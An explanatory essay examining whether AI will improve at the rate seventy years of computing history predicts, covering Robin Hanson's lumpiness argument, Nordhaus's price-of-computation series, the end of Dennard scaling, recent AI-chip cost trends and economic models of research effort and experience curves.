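# Whether AI Will Improve at the Rate Seventy Years of Computing Would Predict

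## The claim and the quantities it concerns

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, researched artificial intelligence (AI) for nine years from the mid-1980s. He has argued since then that the history of computing is the best guide to the future of AI. Electronic computers have improved quickly since they appeared in the 1940s, through many small advances and a few large ones. Hanson expects AI to improve in much the same way until it can do what human workers do, which he estimates will take a century or more. Others expect it far sooner, and some expect it to come suddenly. If Hanson is right, there will be plenty of warning, and we can use a long record to estimate how fast AI is improving today.

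### What Hanson holds

In September 2019 Hanson put the argument to Asya Bergal and Robert Long of AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said the most reasonable default is that "future AI progress looks like past computer science progress", and like technical progress in other fields. His test case was AlphaGo, the program from the company DeepMind that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Hanson granted that AlphaGo was a lump, and that it fits badly with the idea that every team always makes equal progress. But computing had produced lumps before, and he did not think this one was out of line with those of the previous seventy years.

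Lumpiness is the share of total progress that comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones. Much of the argument depends on it because it affects how likely human-level AI is to arrive unexpectedly early. Suppose that human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If a single discovery will bring it, and that discovery could come at any time, the chance is one in 200 every year, or about 2.5% over the next five years. Hanson agrees that such odds would justify preparing now. Suppose instead that it takes a hundred steps (an invented number), one after another, each lasting two years on average and each as unpredictable as the single discovery. The average is still 200 years, but lucky and unlucky steps mostly cancel out, so the standard deviation falls from 200 years to 20. Arrival within five years is then practically impossible. Hanson's phrase for progress through many small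 advances was 10% less or 10% more, which matches a standard deviation of 20 years around an average of 200.

Hanson also gives a reason to expect smooth progress, which is that a big idea usually needs many small ones around it before it works. One objection is that computer science has found only small lumps so far because it has not yet reached the big one. Hanson answers that this assumes intelligence is simple, since hardly any of its parts could be large discoveries if it had 100,000 of them rather than ten. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* defends simplicity, arguing that designs for machines that plan effectively exist and have low complexity, so first-principles computer science can constrain predictions about an unprecedented future where historical trends cannot. This is a fair challenge to the lumpiness argument, but it supplies no date, because even a short program can take a very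 long time to find.

Hanson told AI Impacts that past experience is relevant only while the "regime" stays similar, meaning the kind of problems, tools, people and incentives. He was talking about researchers' reports on their own fields, but the condition applies to any trend. It is sensible, but it could make the claim impossible to refute if every large acceleration were counted afterwards as a new regime. So a forecaster has to name the exceptions in advance. AI systems taking over AI research would be a good candidate because both the people and the tools would change, while bigger budgets alone would be a poor one.

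In November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, Robin Hanson said in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that booms of interest in AI happen about every thirty years, and that the boom of the 2010s was near its tail end or at least past its peak. That judgment now looks wrong, and Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* likens the investment that followed to the Manhattan Project. In the same podcast, Hanson gave the fast view of AI progress a probability of more than one in a thousand and declined to say how much more. Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* reports a figure below 1%, but for the narrower event of a fast takeoff that ends the world.

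Hanson gave his clearest date for human-level AI in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an undated answer that mentions GPT-3 and DALL-E as the demonstrations then in the news. He put his median at roughly 2150, with wide uncertainty, and offered to bet that human-level AI would not come within thirty years. He was still discussing the subject in 2025, in Closer To Truth's *Robin Hanson on the Age of AI and Large Language Models*, but there seems to be no record of him giving a new median in 2025 or 2026 or withdrawing the old one.

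### Three readings

"Looks like past progress" is loose enough to cover three claims of different strength.

- **Constant rate.** AI improves at the long-run average rate of the past.
- **Past range.** The rate varies, but stays between the slowest and the fastest rates already seen.
- **No larger jump.** Whatever the rate does, no sudden advance dwarfs the earlier ones.

Hanson's remarks about AlphaGo support the no-larger-jump reading and little else. He based his estimate of a century or longer on researchers' reports of how far their fields had come, which give a date only if progress continues at the reported rate. One can therefore accept his view of AlphaGo and still reject his date of 2150.

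### Growth rates, breaks and jumps

The readings can be compared by logarithmic growth rate, which is the yearly change in a quantity's natural logarithm. If a quantity goes from x₀ to x₁ in a year, the rate is ln(x₁/x₀). A quantity that doubles every year has a rate of ln 2, or about 0.69 a year. For any steady growth, the rate multiplied by the doubling time in years is 0.69. Doubling every 18 months is therefore a rate of 0.69/1.5 = 0.46 a year, which is growth of about 59% a year and roughly a hundredfold in a decade.

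Now take an imaginary technology whose rate averaged 0.46 a year over its history, with individual decades between 0.2 and 0.8. In the next decade it runs at 0.75. The quantity grows about 1,800-fold where the long-run average would have given a hundredfold, so the constant-rate forecast is wrong by a factor of 18. Yet the rate never left its past range, and no year contained a jump. The constant-rate reading has failed and the other two have held. (The comparison has to be of decades with decades. Single years vary more, and a range taken from them would let almost anything through.)

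A quantity can also leave its trend through a trend break, which is a lasting change in the rate, or a discontinuity, which is a sudden jump in level. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human mental work. In the invented series below, all three quantities double every year up to year 2.

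| Year | Steady trend | Discontinuity | Trend break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 128 | 256 |
| 6 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |

In the discontinuity column, the quantity rises eightfold in year 3. That is three years of progress at the old rate in a single year, so the series ends up two years ahead and then goes back to doubling annually. In the trend-break column, the quantity quadruples every year from year 3 on, and its logarithmic growth rate rises from 0.69 to 1.39. Both columns stand at 64 in year 4, so an observer cannot tell from the level alone which of the two is under way. The quantity passes a million in year 20 on the steady trend, in year 18 with the discontinuity, and in year 11 with the trend break.

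Real cases are just as hard to tell apart at first. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a burst of improvement in AI from late 2024. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* attributes more than two-thirds of their gain to longer thinking time, which developers could not increase again at the same pace without many more and faster chips. If so, that part of the gain was mostly a change of level. The estimate relies on analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who lacked many of the companies' confidential numbers. Only the rate of improvement in later years can settle the question.

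The meaning of "discontinuous" varies in this literature. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* applies the term to sudden changes in the rate of progress as well as sudden jumps in capability, so a trend break qualifies. It also points out that progress can become very fast without either if growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises as the quantity itself rises. Successive doublings might take eight years, four, two, and then one. Such a series would contradict the constant-rate reading immediately and the past-range reading before long, without any jump.

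Hanson expects ordinary progress only until AI reaches human level, and a huge trend break after that. He thinks the world economy could double every few months, instead of every fifteen years, once factories run by human-level AIs can make everything that factories need. If "a few" means three, the economy's logarithmic growth rate would rise from 0.046 to 2.8 a year, a factor of 60.

### Effective compute

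The rate of what, though? The longest record in computing, which the economist William Nordhaus assembled, is of the price of computation, the inflation-adjusted cost of a fixed amount of calculation. AI draws on more than cheap calculation. Developers can spend more money on it, and they can find methods that need less of it. Effective compute puts the three together:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

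Spending is the money that goes on computation, adjusted for inflation. Operations per dollar is the inverse of the price of computation, so it rises at exactly the rate at which the price falls. Algorithmic efficiency expresses how little computation a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance: set it at 1 for some base year, and a method that reaches the same level with a tenth of the computation scores 10. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the growth rates add:

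g(effective compute) = g(spending) + g(operations per dollar) + g(algorithmic efficiency)

Suppose, again with made-up figures, that spending doubles every year (0.69), operations per dollar every two years (0.35) and algorithmic efficiency every year (0.69). These growth rates sum to 1.73 a year, so effective compute doubles in a little under five months. If spending then stops growing, the rate drops to 1.04 and the doubling time lengthens to eight months, even though hardware has kept to its old trend.

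A forecaster who extends the trend in the price of computation projects only one of the three terms in effective compute. A surge of spending can push effective compute well above that forecast even if the technology advances as expected. Econlib suggests that people who underestimated AI may have misjudged how much money would go into it as well as the technology, and adds that progress would have been slower without the investment. But spending cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely, so a growth rate that depends heavily on rising budgets is a poor basis for forecasting decades ahead.

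The sum is exact, but the contributions of its terms are harder to separate. Some methods save little compute on small models and a great deal on large ones, so part of the gain in algorithmic efficiency depends on the spending that made the large models possible. Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, also leaves out the operations the model performs when it answers, which longer thinking time raised.

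### Inputs and measured capabilities

Effective compute is an input to AI systems, and their capabilities, the output, need not improve at the same rate. Suppose effective compute doubles every year, and each doubling also doubles the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) on a test made up of many tasks. Starting from odds of 1 to 64, the share of tasks solved each year is 1.5%, 3%, 6%, 11%, 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80%, 89%, 94%, 97%. The yearly gain rises from about 1.5 percentage points to 17 and falls back to 3, while the input grows at a constant rate. Anyone who looked only at the scores would report a breakthrough in the middle and a plateau at the end, even though the odds doubled every year.

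The choice of measure can also change the measured level of AI ability without changing its rate of improvement. The research organisation METR measures AI models by their time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated reliability. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) gives the horizon of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 26 minutes at 80%, a difference of about five times, or 2.4 doublings. The doubling time is roughly the same at both levels of reliability, so the stricter standard delays the trend by a fixed period but does not slow it. The essay makes a similar point about most tests, which consist largely of well-specified, easily scored tasks that models do better on than ordinary work. Such tests overstate real-world ability, but they would distort its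 rate of improvement only if the gap between test tasks and ordinary ones widened or narrowed over time.

AI's outputs include economic effects as well as capability. Cunningham (2025) arranges the data on AI's effects as a waterfall: benchmarks at the top, then workers' productivity, then adoption by occupation and industry. A gain at one stage may not carry through to the next, for instance when a model passes a test but nobody has yet fitted it into a job. Cunningham recounts that Nordhaus, who looked at measures near the bottom, reasoned in 2021 that an AI-driven explosion should show up as accelerating economic growth and a rising share of income for the owners of capital. He found little evidence of either. That result is compatible with very rapid growth in effective compute over the same years, because compute is at the start of the chain from inputs to economic effects and Nordhaus's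 measures are near the end.

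## The price of computation since 1945

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, traced the price of computation through 253 devices, from clerks with pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. The inflation-adjusted price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, nearly all of it after 1945. Since then the price had fallen at an average logarithmic rate of 0.45 a year, halving roughly every 18 months. On the constant-rate reading of Hanson's claim, a forecaster would project that average forward. But the rate varied widely between decades, and Nordhaus's data end just as the technology behind the fall was changing.

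### How Nordhaus built the series

Nordhaus's unit of computer power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. To get a price, he spread the cost of each machine over its working life, assuming a real interest rate of 10%, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year. He then added operating costs and divided by performance.

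Performance was harder to measure than price. No single test suits both an adding machine and a personal computer, so Nordhaus used a series of tests. Up to about 1944 he used addition time, since almost all commercial machines only added. From the Second World War to the mid-1970s he used a formula that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation published in 1966, which combines word length, memory, calculating time and the time for input and output. For later machines he used instructions per second and then suites of test programs. The 2000 version of SPEC, the best known of these suites, included chess, data compression and quantum physics. He linked each test to the next by rescaling the new scores against a reference machine.

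Chaining tests this way can distort the history even if every test is sound. Suppose that over a decade machines become ten times faster at arithmetic but only five times faster at running whole programs, because memory speed improves less. A series that switches from arithmetic to programs shows a fivefold gain if it switches at the start of the decade and a tenfold gain if it switches at the end. Ideally the tests would weight each task by its economic importance, but Nordhaus had no data for that, and no modern suite does it either.

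The choice of test also mattered in practice. For 30 personal computers sold in 1998 and 1999, performance per dollar grew at 0.38 a year on one popular test and 0.24 on another, even though scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.96. Nordhaus asked the tests' publishers about the discrepancy but got no explanation.

He also checked whether small errors had accumulated along the chain. His colleague Ray Fair had a Dell computer carry out 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions, so that they could compare it directly with a human clerk. The machine was 470 billion times as powerful as the clerk on this test, and 410 billion times as powerful according to the chained index. That is an error of about 15% over a century and a half, so the total looks reliable, at least for arithmetic. The check is much weaker evidence about individual decades, because errors at two links could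 cancel in the total and still shift progress from one decade to another.

Two other biases make the fall in price look slower than it was. First, each test contains only tasks that computers of its day could do, so the index leaves out the benefit of being able to do work that was previously impossible. Second, the index uses the price of the whole computer. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809, of which $218 was for the processor and the rest was for disks, ports, software and a box. Nordhaus estimated that leaving out such extras would raise the yearly decline since 1965 from 0.45 to 0.48.

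### How much the rate varied

Nordhaus fitted a line to the logarithm of the price for 235 of the devices and let its slope change in 1945 and every ten years after that. He states the resulting rates of decline as 45%, 43%, 36%, 22%, 74% and 61% a year. The rates appear as decimals below because a logarithmic decline of 74% a year is an ordinary fall of 52%, and the two are easy to confuse.

| Period beginning | Yearly decline in price (logarithmic) | Halving time | Fall over ten years at that rate |
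|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 90-fold |
| 1955 | 0.43 | 1.6 years | 70-fold |
| 1965 | 0.36 | 1.9 years | 38-fold |
| 1975 | 0.22 | 3.2 years | 9-fold |
| 1985 | 0.74 | 0.9 years | 1,700-fold |
| 1995 | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 440-fold |

The price of computation fell more than three times as fast in the fastest decade as in the slowest, and the two decades were adjacent. A forecaster in 1985 who extended the average rate of the previous forty years would have expected computation to become 38 times cheaper by 1995. It became about 1,700 times cheaper, so the forecast would have been off by a factor of more than 40, even though computing is known for its regular progress.

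Some of this variation may be noise. Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are statistically clear, and the slowdown of 1975 is borderline. Nordhaus also used a cruder method, comparing the typical machine of each calendar decade with that of the next. By that method, the slowest rate was 0.29 rather than 0.22, and the slowdown covered the 1960s as well as the 1970s. He could not establish the slowdown's timing or cause.

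The slow spell may be partly an artefact, since it begins near the point where the series stops using Knight's formula. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) offers some evidence against this. It reports an estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, based on instructions per second per dollar, that also shows slower progress in the 1970s and 1980s. However, Sandberg and Bostrom took their data from John McCallum's collection, which Nordhaus also used, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

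Despite these doubts, the table provides the range that the past-range reading requires. For hardware, that range is about 0.2 to 0.75 a year, measured over decades.

### The break of 1944

Before the electronic computer, the typical machine improved by only about 3 percent a year, which Nordhaus thought was close to productivity growth in the whole economy, and his regression gives a rate indistinguishable from zero. In 1909 the Burroughs company advertised that a clerk who needed nine minutes to add a column of figures by hand could do it in a minute and a half with its calculator. That sixfold gain was most of the total improvement from the skilled clerk to the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s, which was perhaps tenfold.

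The rate then rose about fifteenfold. A statistical test dates the change in slope to 1944, though it cannot distinguish 1944 from the years on either side. Within a few years, relays and vacuum tubes had replaced gears and levers, and designers had worked out how to store a program in the machine's memory. The transistor followed in 1947.

The early data are poor. Nordhaus and an assistant found information on 32 technologies from before 1940, but he considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12 of them, and estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three. An error of that size is small compared with a change that made computation millions of times cheaper. The break also coincides with the switch from addition time to Knight's formula, but the switch probably did not cause it, because addition time alone improved at very nearly the same rate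 as the full index between 1900 and 1978.

A forecaster in 1940 who extended the fairly steady trend in ninety years of data, a rate of 0.03, would have expected computation to be about four times cheaper by 1985. It became about two million times cheaper. More data from the mechanical era would not have helped him, since the price series contained no sign of the change. He would have needed to know about work on electronic circuits and to guess that it would succeed.

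Hanson's seventy years of computing begin just after the break, so they include no change of rate that large. Starting the record in 1850 would include this enormous change and give a precedent for another. Hanson's condition that the regime must stay similar gives him a reason to start in 1945, since AI runs on electronic computers and has little to do with mechanical calculators. That seems right for hardware, but the forecaster in 1940 could have defended his own trend in the same way.

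### A rising rate or a few breaks

If the rate has changed so much, perhaps it was never constant to begin with. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested this on six series, which cover data storage, data transmission and calculating speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the record-setting devices, those that beat everything before them, and fitted a curve of the form

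y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the level and the initial pace. The interesting parameter is λ. As it approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential with a constant doubling time. If it is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year, namely 0.69 times the size of λ. With λ at −0.1, for example, the doubling time would shorten by about 25 days a year, and a quantity that now doubles every two years would reach a doubling time of zero in 29 years.

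In all six series, λ was statistically significantly below zero. Nagy and colleagues therefore rejected a constant exponential rate but could not reject a rising one. They did not expect the curve to hold indefinitely. Such growth must break down before the doubling time reaches zero, because performance would then be infinite, which is physically impossible.

A single shift between two constant rates could also explain the result, instead of a rising rate. The researchers tested this by fitting two exponential trends joined at one break, whose date they estimated from the data. On a criterion that penalises extra parameters, this model did better than the smooth curve in five of the six series, but by margins too small to be decisive. They still distrusted it, because anyone who allows two trends has no good reason to rule out a third. Unlike Nordhaus, they did not treat their break dates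 as technological revolutions.

Their objection is good, but Nordhaus's rates by decade still look more like breaks than smooth acceleration. The rate drifted down for forty years, from 0.45 to 0.22, and then more than tripled. The test also covers the mechanical and electronic eras together, and any series that combines rates of 0.03 and 0.45 will fail a test for constancy. It therefore does not settle whether the rate has risen since 1945, the period the constant-rate reading describes. Their data also came from a 2006 compilation, so they do not show what happened afterward.

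### Why density, clock speed and cost parted company

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on an integrated circuit had doubled every year since its invention. Ten years later he lengthened the doubling time to two years. Moore's law describes how many transistors chip makers managed to fit on a chip, with a growing amount of research effort, and not the speed or price of computation. Prices had already been falling quickly for twenty years by 1965, and from 1982 to 2001 computer power grew faster than Moore's law suggests, by 0.18 a year on Nordhaus's figures.

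People came to use Moore's law as shorthand for all progress in computing because density, speed and price improved together for so long. They improved together because of Dennard scaling, the regularity that as transistors shrank, the power each needed fell in proportion to its area. A chip of a given size therefore drew about the same power however many transistors it held. Makers could fit in twice as many, and run them at a higher clock speed (the number of steps a processor takes each second), without the chip overheating.

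Dennard scaling ended around 2004, and after that a faster clock produced more heat than a chip could shed. Muehlhauser and Rieber show in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that clock speed left its exponential trend in 2004 while transistor counts stayed on theirs. Chip makers used the extra transistors to put multiple processors, or cores, on the same chip instead of building a single faster one.

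More cores help only if the work can be divided among them. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, measured this effect with SPEC scores, which cover both the time to finish one task and the number of tasks finished in a given time. Between 2005 and 2015, the price of computation on whole numbers fell at 0.25 a year measured by tasks finished, and at 0.14 measured by the time for a single task. The rates already differed between 2000 and 2005, at 0.59 and 0.25. After 2005, single-task speed grew more slowly than before, but the number of tasks processors could finish in a given time kept growing at about its old rate until around 2015.

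Most of the computation in neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is easy to split into separate calculations. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which chip makers designed for video, perform many such calculations at once, and AI researchers began to adopt them around 2010. This let the researchers keep turning additional transistors into speed when the writers of most ordinary programs could not.

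Memory and disk storage also fell behind their earlier trends. According to a standard textbook cited by Muehlhauser and Rieber, the capacity of memory chips quadrupled every three years for two decades (a rate of 0.46), then doubled every two years from 1998 (0.35), and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010 (0.17). The price of disk storage had fallen exponentially for about thirty years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed fairly flat, at least until 2014.

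### The slowdown after 2015

Coyle and Hampton set out to extend Nordhaus's series to 2022. They report their rates in base-10 logarithms, which have to be multiplied by 2.303 to be comparable with his. The table shows the yearly decline in price for GPUs and for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers.

| Period | CPUs | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 0.45 | no data |
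| 2005–2015 | 0.21 | 0.33 (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

A decline of 0.03 a year matches the rate for mechanical calculators. This figure is probably too pessimistic, because it averages four tests that disagree. On one of them, which times single tasks using decimal numbers, the price of computation rose by 0.14 a year after 2015. On the other three, it fell by an average of 0.09 a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and similar uses may have pushed up the price of chips that are good at decimal arithmetic. Shortages during the pandemic may have worsened the slowdown, but it began before them.

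The two columns are hard to combine because nobody knows how much of the world's computing runs on GPUs. If the share had reached 5% by the end of the period, the combined price fell at a rate of 0.04 a year after 2015. If it had reached half, the rate was 0.19. The price of cloud computing, where customers rent machines by the hour, also fell more slowly after the mid-2010s. AI Impacts found a similar rate for GPUs in an overlapping period. From about 2011 to 2017, the cheapest hardware was on course to become ten times cheaper every 10 to 16 years, a rate of 0.14 to 0.23 a year.

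CPUs improved more slowly than computing did in the slowest of Nordhaus's decades, so the prediction that the rate would stay within its past range failed for them. The estimated rate for GPUs was also slightly below that decade's, although the margin of error (0.11 to 0.26) includes it. Neither rate continued the steady rise that Nagy and colleagues found.

### AI chips since 2023

The most recent figures are for chips that companies buy specifically for AI. The research organisation Epoch AI added up the computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, and divided it by what buyers spent on them in constant dollars. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, which is a logarithmic rate of 0.40 and a doubling time of 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave the same growth rate in November 2026. The logarithmic rate is a little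 below Nordhaus's average of 0.45, well inside his range, and a quarter of the rate at which training compute has grown.

Performance per dollar rose at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of chips. The 90% confidence interval for the overall growth rate is wide, from 36% to 66% a year, because there are only twelve quarters of data. A series this short can easily look like a plateau or a boom, depending on whether it ends before or after buyers adopt a new generation of chips.

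Much of the change from 0.19 to 0.40 may reflect a difference in measurement rather than a recovery. Coyle and Hampton counted ordinary 32-bit operations, which are calculations on numbers stored as 32 binary digits. Recent AI chips get much of their power from tensor cores, circuits dedicated to multiplying tables of numbers, and from shorter number formats that are less precise but faster. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the raw number of operations per second had risen by only about 20% a year, with tensor cores and shorter formats adding to that. Its newer series includes the gain from tensor cores. It also multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same result.

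A comparison of individual chips suggests the same. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 cost about 5.5 times as much as its P100 had in 2016, after inflation, and delivered roughly 200 times the performance. Epoch AI calculates that it was 37 times as cost-effective, a rate of improvement of 0.40 a year over nine years. Epoch's price data also imply that the H100, Nvidia's leading chip in early 2023, was already about 13 times as cost-effective as the P100, or about 0.36 a year. On these figures, improvement in AI hardware did not slow sharply after 2015 and sped up only slightly after 2023. The figures cover three products from one company, so they are suggestive at best, but they fit the explanation that AI avoided much of the slowdown by using specialised chips.

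The comparison with Nordhaus is inexact in other ways. He included operating costs, while Epoch AI counts only the price of the chip or its module, excluding the server and electricity. Epoch AI takes performance from the makers' specifications, which real workloads seldom reach. It values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made, but Nvidia's at the selling price, which includes a large profit margin. If competition reduced that margin, computation would become cheaper without technical progress, but only until the margin was gone.

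Electricity has become a larger concern as data centres have grown. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that operations per unit of energy increase at a logarithmic rate of 0.34 a year, doubling about every two years, which is close to the rate for price. AI chips seem to have kept becoming more energy-efficient at a good pace even without Dennard scaling, but the amount of computation has grown much faster, so total power use has risen.

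Counting operations may also be the wrong way to measure chips that mostly run finished models. A model that works on a long task by itself needs fast memory and fast connections between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 estimate that accounts for these needs, in which capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold in one year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures describe the same chips, bought with the same money, so the growth factor for such work per dollar of hardware was about 1.8 times that for arithmetic per dollar.

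## Why computing kept improving at a high rate

Computing's past rate of improvement can be used to forecast AI only if whatever sustained that rate also applies to AI. To explain the rate, economists and engineers point to growing research effort, growing production, a succession of new devices, and an industry that planned for the trend to continue. Most of the evidence concerns chips, which is a reasonable focus because the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) cites rough calculations suggesting that better chips were a major source, and perhaps the main one, of the gains in price and performance across information technology.

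### Growing research effort

Economists often describe the progress of a technology with this equation:

g(A) = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and g(A) is its logarithmic growth rate. R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research speeds up growth, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder further gains become as the technology improves. A fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever if β is zero, but their percentage gains shrink over time if β is positive.

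Suppose that research effort grows at a constant rate n. Then R^λ grows at λn, which raises g(A), while A^(−β) shrinks at β × g(A), which lowers it. If A is growing faster than λn/β, the second effect is larger and progress slows down. If A is growing more slowly than that, progress speeds up. Either way it settles at

g(A) = λn/β

A steady trend in the technology therefore requires research effort to keep growing.

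Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research Moore's law needed. They assumed that transistor counts grew at a constant 0.35 a year from 1971 to 2014, doubling every two years. To calculate research effort, they added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree. This gives the number of graduates the money could have hired, which isn't a headcount because companies also spend research money on equipment and materials. That number rose eighteenfold, or 0.068 a year. If λ is 1, β is about 0.2.

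That is a low value, meaning that each doubling of the transistor count made the next one only about 15% harder. For the productivity of the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4, so each doubling would make the next one ten times harder. Research effort grew somewhat faster in chips than in the economy as a whole (0.068 a year against 0.043), but this explains little of why chips improved at 0.35 a year and the economy's productivity at 0.015. Chips improved so quickly mainly because the difficulty rose so slowly. However, the comparison depends on the unit used to measure improvement. If a chip's usefulness grew only with the square root of its transistor count, β measured by usefulness would be about 0.4.

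The factor of 18 is uncertain too, though every version of the count shows a large increase. Many of the companies also did research unrelated to Moore's law. When Bloom and colleagues counted each company's spending in proportion to the share of its patents that were for semiconductors, the factor fell to 8, and a broader count raised it to 26. Some of the money also went into making chips use less energy. Missing data from early companies would exaggerate the rise, so they included firms that have since disappeared. Intel's research effort grew 347-fold, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's estimated spending in 1971.

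Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object to Bloom and colleagues' definition of an idea as a fixed percentage improvement. If an idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold over the same period, because the yearly gain in transistors was more than a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971. This is a good objection to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but it makes no difference to a forecaster, who wants to know how much research it takes to keep up a percentage growth rate. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title.

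In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) raise a more troublesome objection for forecasting. They found that patents per dollar of research rose among American firms between 1977 and 2017, although patents are only a rough measure of ideas and their data cover the whole economy. They also point out that the equation can always match the data if economists choose a new β for each industry and period. For chips, Bloom and colleagues calculated β from the same growth rates it is supposed to explain. A better test would be to see whether the growth of transistor counts follows when research effort changes pace.

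If the equation is right, the trend weakens gradually once research effort stops growing. The growth rate halves after 1/(λn) years. For chips, with λ at 1, that is about 15 years, by which time transistor counts would double every four years instead of every two. A forecaster could easily miss the change at first, since the growth rate would still be 0.29 after three years.

AI companies have increased their research effort far faster than chip makers did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the quantity of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. The paper assumes that total research effort triples every year, a logarithmic rate of 1.10. At that pace, research effort would rise eighteenfold in two years and eight months, an increase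 that took the chip industry 43 years.

So the condition holds for AI now, but it cannot hold at this rate for long. A company with 5,000 employees that tripled its staff every year would have 1.2 million after five years. Growth in research effort has to slow unless AI systems supply the additional effort, and the effect would come sooner than it did in chips. The same formula implies that if research effort stopped growing, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would halve in about eleven months.

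Long-run progress depends on λ/β, the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. For chips it was about 5. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1 for AI algorithms, because they assume that algorithmic efficiency also triples every year. If AI research grew only as fast as chip research did, algorithmic efficiency would eventually double once a decade.

Even a ratio of 1 may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues obtained it by dividing one growth rate by the other. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) found that this method overstated the returns to research in computer chess, probably by a lot. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that the estimates for AI come from years when computation was growing rapidly, so bigger budgets may have made possible some of the gains attributed to research.

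### Growing production

Theodore Wright found in 1936 that the cost of building an aeroplane fell as manufacturers built more of them. In his explanation, which *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) summarises, workers gained experience, wasted less material and got better tools. His result, now called Wright's law, is that cost falls by a fixed fraction each time cumulative output doubles:

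y = B × x^(−w)

Here y is the cost of one unit, x is the total number of units produced so far, and B and w are constants. If w is 0.32, every doubling of x cuts the cost by 20%, whether x rises from 100 to 200 or from one million to two million.

The generalised form of Moore's law says that cost falls exponentially with time, regardless of production. It gives the same forecast as Wright's law if cumulative output grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative output grows at a rate g while cost falls at a rate m. The logarithm of cost then falls by m/g for every unit increase in the logarithm of cumulative output. This is Wright's law with w = m/g, as Sahal pointed out in 1979.

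Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. They used hindcasting, fitting each law to the early years of a series and then predicting the later ones. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The gap between the laws was only about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies. In nearly every case cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially, and the fitted value of w was close to m/g. The database had too few technologies whose output did not grow exponentially to separate the laws.

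Irregular production helps less than one might expect. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that cumulative output stays fairly smooth even if annual output fluctuates, because a few bad years hardly affect a running total.

The laws do give different predictions for what happens after production stops growing. Suppose a product's cumulative output has been doubling every two years, and its makers then hold annual output constant. The next doubling takes 2.9 years, the one after that 5.8, and the third 11.5. Under Wright's law, each further cut in cost of the same percentage then takes twice as long as the last, while under Moore's law cost keeps falling at the same rate. The effects of production and research are also hard to separate. Chip makers pay for research out of sales, and cheaper chips sell in larger numbers, so while production and research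 were both growing, either could have driven the improvement.

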